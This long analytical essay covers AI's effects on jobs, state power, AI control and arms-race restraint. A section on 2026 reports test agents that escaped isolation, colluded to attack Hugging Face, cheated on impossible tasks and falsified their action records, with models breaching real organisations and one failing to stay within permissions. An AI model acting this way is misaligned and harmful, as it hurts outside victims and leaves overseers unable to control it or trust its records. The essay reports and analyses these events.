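Remote work, as measured here, accounts for only a small part of the gap. Education accounts for about half, and once the comparison allows for all three factors, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' jobs, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so allowing for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the second interpretation.

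Graduates' unemployment is weaker evidence that AI is displacing workers. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The institute attributes much of the rise to weak hiring across the economy. Employ America, another policy group, points out that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before generative AI was widely used. According to Money, Yale's Budget Lab found that 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations had changed about as much as it had at the same stage of earlier technologies.

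These findings conflict with the payroll data less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and becomes a sales assistant is still employed, and some occupations can lose entry-level jobs without changing the national mix of jobs much. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers for exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. But those falls began in 2022, which also fits Deming's timing.

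The payroll figures come from ADP, whose sample contains too many large firms, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Employment in exposed and less exposed jobs also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues reply that exposed young workers had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall is new. The fall has also continued long after interest rates peaked. But they describe their findings as patterns and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

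AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much. Most of the young people affected seem to have found other work, since total employment for ages 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, though it grew for every older group. These figures are weak evidence of how people would fare against a much more capable AI.

### If states and firms no longer need people

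Kulveit and colleagues worry about more than lost wages. They argue that governments and companies serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, but soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and workers can strike. This dependence helped persuade states to educate their populations and extend political rights, and it contributed to some of the reforms British workers won in the nineteenth century.

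AI could gradually remove governments' dependence on their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing and paperwork, a government could ignore its citizens with much less harm to itself. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, if companies and ministries replaced people because AI was cheaper or better and they were under pressure from rivals doing the same.

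Governments could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would replace one problem with another, because citizens would then depend on the government for their income. The government would depend less on citizens' taxes, so they would lose much of their power over it and would have to trust it to keep paying them.

Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Rulers who get their money from oil or minerals have less reason to build schools. But outcomes vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in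 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per 1,000 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that Oman's rulers spent more on their people because they feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. A study cited in the same paper found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

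This weakens the argument as it applies to established democracies. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway, which is true, but many are democratic enough for the comparison to be encouraging. A better answer is that Norway has never faced the full problem, because oil supplies only about 30% of its government's revenue and its soldiers and civil servants are still people.

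Pensioners fit the theory less well. Most no longer work, so they can't threaten a government by going on strike. Yet democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and younger people expect to grow old. Children in Britain's cotton mills had even less power, but adults campaigned for laws to protect them. People can evidently do well without economic leverage. But both groups had working relatives and fellow citizens to support them, and nobody knows how long their protection would last if almost everyone lacked that leverage.

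Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička argues that people would organise, strike and vote against what was happening, and might do so in anticipation, before AI could replace them. This seems right, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder for people to act together.

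The order in which AI replaces people could matter a great deal. If it displaced programmers and clerks long before it could replace police officers and soldiers, millions of angry people could still vote, and the government would still need people to enforce its orders. If a government automated its security forces first, people could lose much of that protection while they still had their jobs, and perhaps before many saw any reason to protest.

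## Does AI pose a control problem that earlier technologies did not?

Even AI systems that did exactly what they were told could leave citizens with less power over their governments. Some researchers have a separate fear that AI systems will act against the people running them and that nobody will be able to stop them. Earlier machines also did things their operators did not want, and often killed people, but engineers and lawmakers made most of these machines much safer by learning from accidents. The dispute over AI is largely about whether they can make it safer in the same way.

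### How boilers and airliners became safe

Between 1816 and 1848, 233 boiler explosions on American steamboats killed 2,562 people, according to the federal Patent Office. Passengers could not tell whether a boiler was safe, and captains who ran theirs dangerously hard could arrive first and win business. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, burst boilers on purpose to find out why they failed. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which limited working pressure, required tests and created federal inspectors who licensed pilots and engineers. Explosions became less common, though one on the steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people in 1865.

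The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Its makers had repeatedly pressurised a test section of the cabin, which survived the equivalent of more than 15,000 flights. In January 1954 a Comet that had made only 1,290 flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. Engineers made dozens of changes, mostly to guard against fire, and the airline resumed flights in March. Two weeks later another Comet broke up and killed 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal tore, which pointed to fatigue. The makers' test had misled them because they had earlier overloaded the same cabin section, which happened to make it more resistant to cracking.

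Designers of later airliners used the investigators' findings, and flying became far safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimate that commercial flights had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The method worked even though the original test was misleading and the first repairs missed the cause. Each accident left wreckage and plenty of people alive to examine it. The repairs also lasted, because a boiler can't adapt to get around them.

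In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies in many industries, including steamboats and aviation, competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They expect this approach to work for AI too, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Cruise, which expanded aggressively, lost its licence and later shut down, while the more cautious Waymo leads the industry. They acknowledge that the approach has worked less well for social media, partly because harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to prove than harm from a car.

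### Why AI might be different

Engineers design a boiler part by part, but developers do not specify how a modern AI system makes its decisions. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and researchers understand only some of what those numbers do. The system may therefore learn to pursue a goal its developers did not intend. One AI, trained to score points in a boat-racing game, kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race.

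The AI in the boat game was harmless because it could do nothing except steer. A system able to make long-term plans could be more dangerous, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and access, and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off. A capable system could therefore resist correction without hating people. It might also behave well during tests if it could infer that developers would retrain it for behaving badly.

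Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a stark version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a summary in the essay *Contra Collier on IABIED*, they argue that an AI far more capable than people would pursue its own arbitrary aims, seek power because power helps with almost any aim, and eliminate humanity as a competitor and a threat. On this account, developers would have only one chance to get its values right, because nobody would be left to try again after a failure.

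Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares controlling advanced AI with sending a probe to Mars. In 1982 NASA sent its Viking 1 lander a software update meant to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so NASA could no longer send updates to correct that mistake or any other.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can experiment on weaker AI systems first, but he doubts that this will teach them enough. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a sensible thief would repay the ten dollars.

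If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, a standard rule of thumb puts its true failure rate below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But the rule applies only if later tasks resemble the tests. The Comet's makers got an excellent result from testing a cabin section that differed from the real aircraft in a way they had overlooked. Similarly, any test of an AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe differs from a situation in which an AI could cause one. Unlike a cabin section, an AI might be able to tell the two situations apart.

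The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, is more moderate. Its definition of loss of control, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers cases in which AI systems escape everyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), set out two requirements for the scenarios people usually discuss. Some AI systems would need abilities well beyond those of systems at the time, which could undermine human control. They would also have to use those abilities, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault.

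According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the abilities relevant to a loss of control include evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown, and current systems may show early signs of them. The 2026 report also found that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. In the earlier edition, some experts considered it implausible, others considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

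That middle position is easy to underrate. If each new generation of AI carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over twenty generations would be about 18%. If the disasters were reversible, people would probably learn from each one and make the next less likely, as they did with air crashes.

### Would smaller failures teach enough?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, replies in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that developers can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. For example, they might catch an AI attempting to take over. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right first time, such as the moon landing. They usually do so by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres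 of the Moon's surface.

Two AI safety researchers quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay are also more hopeful than he is. Paul Christiano expects developers to learn a lot through trial and error about what works. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied that developers would learn something, but denies that it will be enough. NASA, they say, learned a great deal from earlier probes and still lost the Mars Observer in 1992–93. This seems a fair reading of the essay. But the important quantity is how often careful people fail at their only attempt, and historical analogies show only that they can. Yudkowsky also uses the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany went around in 1940. One commenter pointed out that Germany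 also had only one attempt at that invasion, and it succeeded.

Another commenter suggested comparing how quickly a system goes wrong with how quickly people can notice and correct the problem. NASA could no longer correct Viking 1 once its antenna moved. On Mars Observer, fuel vapour probably leaked undetected for months. This comparison is more useful than asking whether humanity gets "one try", because investigators can measure both speeds in real incidents.

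### Can people control AI from outside?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI system even if they haven't given it the right aims. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Most of the methods they propose come from existing engineering. Companies can give a system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, and stop it automatically when it crosses a limit. They can also use simpler, more reliable AI systems to check more capable ones.

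They doubt that having a person approve every decision would work well, because the person would either slow everything down or approve whatever appeared on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that offers evidence for the second danger. Its 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to trust AI systems with important decisions only after the systems have done well at minor ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

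This works well for weeding out systems that blunder, but less well for a system that behaves until it has something to gain by misbehaving, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but consider it an engineering problem. They think those looking for deception have the advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems. Whether that advantage is big enough depends on how well researchers can interpret those internals, which they can do only partly.

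*AI is not normal technology* calls the idea that control needs no breakthrough "deeply wrong". Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, as when astronomers first gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth and then ruled out an impact. The essay disputes this description, arguing that the risk is more like that of nuclear war, which no amount of observation will settle in advance.

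The slow spread of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise elsewhere, gives little protection here. They concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker using AI does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They do not expect the transition to be "smooth by default", and they want governments to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. An AI system acting on its own could also avoid the delays of organisational adoption, so the case for external control cannot rely on those delays.

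Other critics question whether a very capable AI would have dangerous aims. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare argues that their thesis depends on three questions they do not settle: how hard it is to give AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Today's chatbots usually interpret vague instructions sensibly, which is encouraging. Yudkowsky would answer that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too. Nobody has a superhuman system to examine, so both sides are mostly extrapolating on this point.

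### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of several models that had fewer safeguards than its released products. It meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but failed at both.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many agents had accidentally received impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one declined, according to a passage quoted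 in a discussion of METR's report.

The agents also researched ways to alter the records of their actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as METR could tell, the agents did this to get past a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

The attack did real but limited harm. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. They reached an internal database, passwords and other secrets, some of the company's source code, and five customer datasets that seemed connected to the test.

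People corrected the problem more slowly than it developed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, about a week after the attack had ended. METR reports that activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and that it does not know why so many ended together. OpenAI had not yet traced the activity to its agents, so supervision probably did little to stop the attack.

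On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These cases make it harder to blame July's events on one careless company.

Then in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

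Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that GPT-6.1 Astra roughly fits their prediction, because it misbehaved in tests and its developer held it back. They can also argue that the July incident showed that control was poor, not that control is hard. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the models lacked the safeguards and automatic review used in OpenAI's products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype the company never intended to release. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* also blames how people managed the system, though Recorded Future sells security services and has an interest in that diagnosis.

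But the prototype harmed another company even though it was never released. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that risks arise when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed". The July incident and the breaches at Anthropic were clear exceptions. Their robot was supposed to reveal its faults in a harmless setting, but these tests did the damage themselves. A leading AI company also failed at basic isolation in a test it knew was about hacking. That counts against their optimism, because even if control is easy in principle, a company has to get it right every time.

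Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the agents worked around their restrictions and tampered with evidence without anyone asking them to, and that the public knows only about the cases somebody caught. But the events fit their theory imperfectly. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR's findings do not suggest that they sought lasting power or were hostile to people. They were also clumsy enough to leave tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, which is the kind of early, visible failure that Marks had hoped for.

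### Which part of the problem is new

Much of this also happened with steamboats. Companies under competitive pressure ran a dangerous process with poor safeguards, outsiders suffered, and changes followed. The first fixes may also have been incomplete, as they were with the Comet. On 20 September an agent in training got past another of OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company then paused most work with its most capable models.

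The investigation was less like the air-crash investigations that made flying safe. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. To read about 1,300 very long transcripts, they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report acknowledges every important removal. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its drafting. American air-crash investigators have legal powers to demand evidence and do not need an invitation from the airline.

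Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy centre at Georgetown University, urged the company to publish far more about the attack "so we can learn from it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Limited disclosure and limited access for investigators are familiar problems that governments know how to fix.

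AI systems that tamper with records pose a newer problem. People have often falsified safety records, but a machine like a boiler could not falsify its own. If the system under investigation can edit the evidence, investigators need records it cannot reach, and they can no longer assume that a clean record means a safe system. Cooperation between the agents is also new. Safety engineers often rely on backups because they expect two parts to rarely fail at once. Hundreds of copies of similar models can fail in the same way and help one another fail, so using one copy to monitor another may add less safety than it seems to.

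Both nuclear weapons and AI could cause irreversible harm, but an AI system can also work against its own safeguards, for example because doing so helps it score well on a test. No earlier technology combined these two risks. The events of 2026 demonstrated only that AI systems can work against their safeguards. They came nowhere near an irreversible disaster, and we cannot use them to estimate how likely one is.

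They do show that developers can still learn from the failures they notice. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That seems too pessimistic if AI systems stay as easy to catch as they were in July, but it could be right if their ability to hide what they do improves faster than people's ability to detect it.

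## What does the nuclear precedent show about restraint between rivals?

If AI systems might learn to hide what they do before people learn to catch them, developers could reduce the danger by slowing down. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said they wanted to slow down, but they mostly kept going. They may have been sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to be the only one that does.

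### Why rivals race

In this example, two companies must each decide whether to slow down or race. In the table, higher numbers are better outcomes, and company A's number comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best if both slow down, when each gets 4. A company that slows down alone gets nothing, while one that races gets 3 if the other slows down and 2 if the other races too. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A can expect 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better only if p is more than two thirds. Two companies that would both prefer a slower pace will therefore race if each is only 60% sure that the other will slow down.

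This is harder with more companies, if one company racing is enough to spoil the slowdown. A company that is 90% sure that each of its four rivals will slow down can be only 66% sure that all four will, assuming they decide independently. On these numbers, it would still race.

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by racing no matter what the other did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the first version, companies mainly need a way to check on each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody also has to punish the companies that race. A penalty worth more than 2 points would work in either version. A government can impose one on a company, but nobody can easily impose one on the United States or China.

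### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons are the usual test case for whether rival states can escape this problem. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of these works start with the first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons.

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity itself. Under his plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the controls were working, the United States would give up its bombs.

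The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries destroying their bombs first and settling the inspections later. Each government was asking the other to slow down alone for a while. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit inspectors under Baruch's plan while America still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required America to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

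Soviet leaders also expected America and its allies to dominate the new authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington for the plan's failure. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet scientists tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Toby Ord infers from this spying that AI companies should not count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work, because rivals would be close behind.

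Zaidi and Dafoe still find something encouraging in the episode. For a few years after 1945, influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon, an idea that would normally have seemed naive.

### What later agreements achieved

The two superpowers had built more than 60,000 warheads between them by the mid-1980s, but they had more success in keeping bombs away from other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised not to build any and to admit inspectors, and they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

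The inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), measure and seal nuclear material, install cameras and compare what they find with the operators' records. With plutonium, they aim to notice if 8 kilograms go missing, which is roughly enough for a first bomb. The system has failed at times. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Where countries did hold back, the treaty was not the only reason, since American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build their own bombs.

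Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading further. It was mainly an agreement between the superpowers to hold back everyone else. An agreement to slow down the leading AI developers themselves would be closer to the Baruch Plan, which failed.

The treaty also did not make existing weapons safe. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

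If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. We therefore can't tell from the record how much of the outcome was due to leaders' care and how much to luck.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

AI companies began with their own pauses. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and paused more of its work in September. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Employees of leading AI companies also published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the phrase in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

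Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little when people first called for one in 2023, because studying the AI of that time to learn about deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is worried because AI is speeding up AI research, and because a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

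He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The evaluators would help with the first version of the race, in which companies mainly need to know what their rivals are doing.

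Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

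Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the essay was an offer to restrict output and that his rivals accepted it in their posts, an agreement that would break American competition law. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) reports that lawyers at Vinson & Elkins consider joint safety tests lawful but think an agreement to slow innovation would be hard to defend. Amodei had asked the government for a limited exemption, but Hanley and Rao call such requests a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

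The companies went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but called for a slower pace set by law. His proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. His own company, Anthropic, has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

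This delay is real but small. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue at Anthropic. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, a rival that kept working for those six weeks would increase that length by about 27%. A leading company can probably accept such a delay once or twice, but not one lasting the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a big difference.

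On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

Critics suspect that the companies want rules for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford to comply and start-ups could not. Anthropic also had investors to impress, having raised $81.3 billion in a share sale on 19 November. But a company can profit from a necessary rule, so its motives don't show whether the rule is good. An Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that eleven weeks after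 Amodei's first essay, the United States had a voluntary accord and no new laws.

### Washington and Beijing

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Soviet leaders objected to Baruch's plan for much the same reason.

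The objection has some basis. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Under such a plan, China would be agreeing to stay behind, and Boudreaux and colleagues warned that rivals would not see a plan like this as fair.

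The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

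EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed any global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in decisions about major military action. In the same week, the US government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

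None of this requires either country to develop AI more slowly. The promise about military decisions would also be hard to check, because software that only recommends a strike might need little change before it could order one. But small steps came first with nuclear weapons too. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did so after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and no AI incident has yet frightened Trump and Xi in that way.

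### Is AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons?

The two technologies differ enough that an overall comparison hides a good deal.

| Factor | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Easier to restrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips and large data centres | Nuclear weapons |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy a model | Nuclear weapons |
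| Civilian use | Most reactors use uranium too weak for a bomb | The same model can do useful and harmful work | Nuclear weapons |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | AI, within one country |
| Danger to the developer | Mainly from a rival's reply | Also from losing control of its own system | AI, if developers believe in the danger |

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a data centre big enough to train a leading model is hard to hide. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors concentrated on hardware and developed their methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but note that they are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation.

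A limit on chips would also become less effective over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed for a given result by two thirds a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk nearly as fast.

A worse problem is that AI models can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can check for stolen plutonium by measuring how much is left, but copying a model leaves the original untouched. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* argues that treaties like those used in arms control may be too slow because models spread so cheaply once released.

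Inspectors can also distinguish uranium enriched to about 4% for a power station from uranium enriched to 90% for a bomb, although the same plant may be able to produce both. AI has no such dividing line, because a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or attack it. OpenAI suggests basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That would give inspectors a number to check, but later training or better tools can make a model much better at long tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

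Evaluators inside a company could learn much more, and bank supervisors already work this way. Between rival states, the same access would expose valuable secrets. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz also covers, found that sharing more complex safety technology required closer technical work and more trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information.

Private ownership makes AI easier to restrain inside one country. The American government could require every American company to wait 90 days and fine those that didn't, a penalty the race now lacks. Companies that want to slow down would no longer have to trust one another or worry about being sued for agreeing to do so. But the present government doesn't want to do this, and customers and investors would lose money in a way nobody did when Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb.

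There is no such authority between states. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each country deter the others by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at dominance through superhuman AI. Sabotage might work as a penalty, but a government would have to detect the project in time and attack it without starting a war.

The danger to the developer may matter more than any of these practical differences. A government that built a bomb could expect to control it. If an AI might escape its developer's control, winning the race could be worth less than slowing down together, and each rival would need only reassurance that the others would slow down too. If leaders believe the winner will control everything, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and few promises to slow down will hold. Hiroshima showed everyone what a bomb could do, but governments and experts still disagree about whether AI could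 escape control.

AI therefore looks harder to restrain between rival states and easier to restrain among companies in one country. Most of the leading companies are American and China is behind, so the United States could slow its companies without a treaty and still stay ahead, as long as the delay was somewhat shorter than their lead. But the chip restrictions that help protect that lead also give China less reason to trust an agreement. The United States had a comparable lead between 1946 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb, and it expanded its stockpile from about ten bombs to more than a hundred.

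## Are today's societies better prepared than earlier ones?

Even if rival companies and states fail to slow AI, societies can prepare for its effects. In 1830 a Lancashire weaver who could no longer earn a living had no vote and no unemployment insurance, and depended on his parish for help. An office worker in a rich country today has far more protection, although governments built most of it for other problems.

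### What governments have gained since 1830

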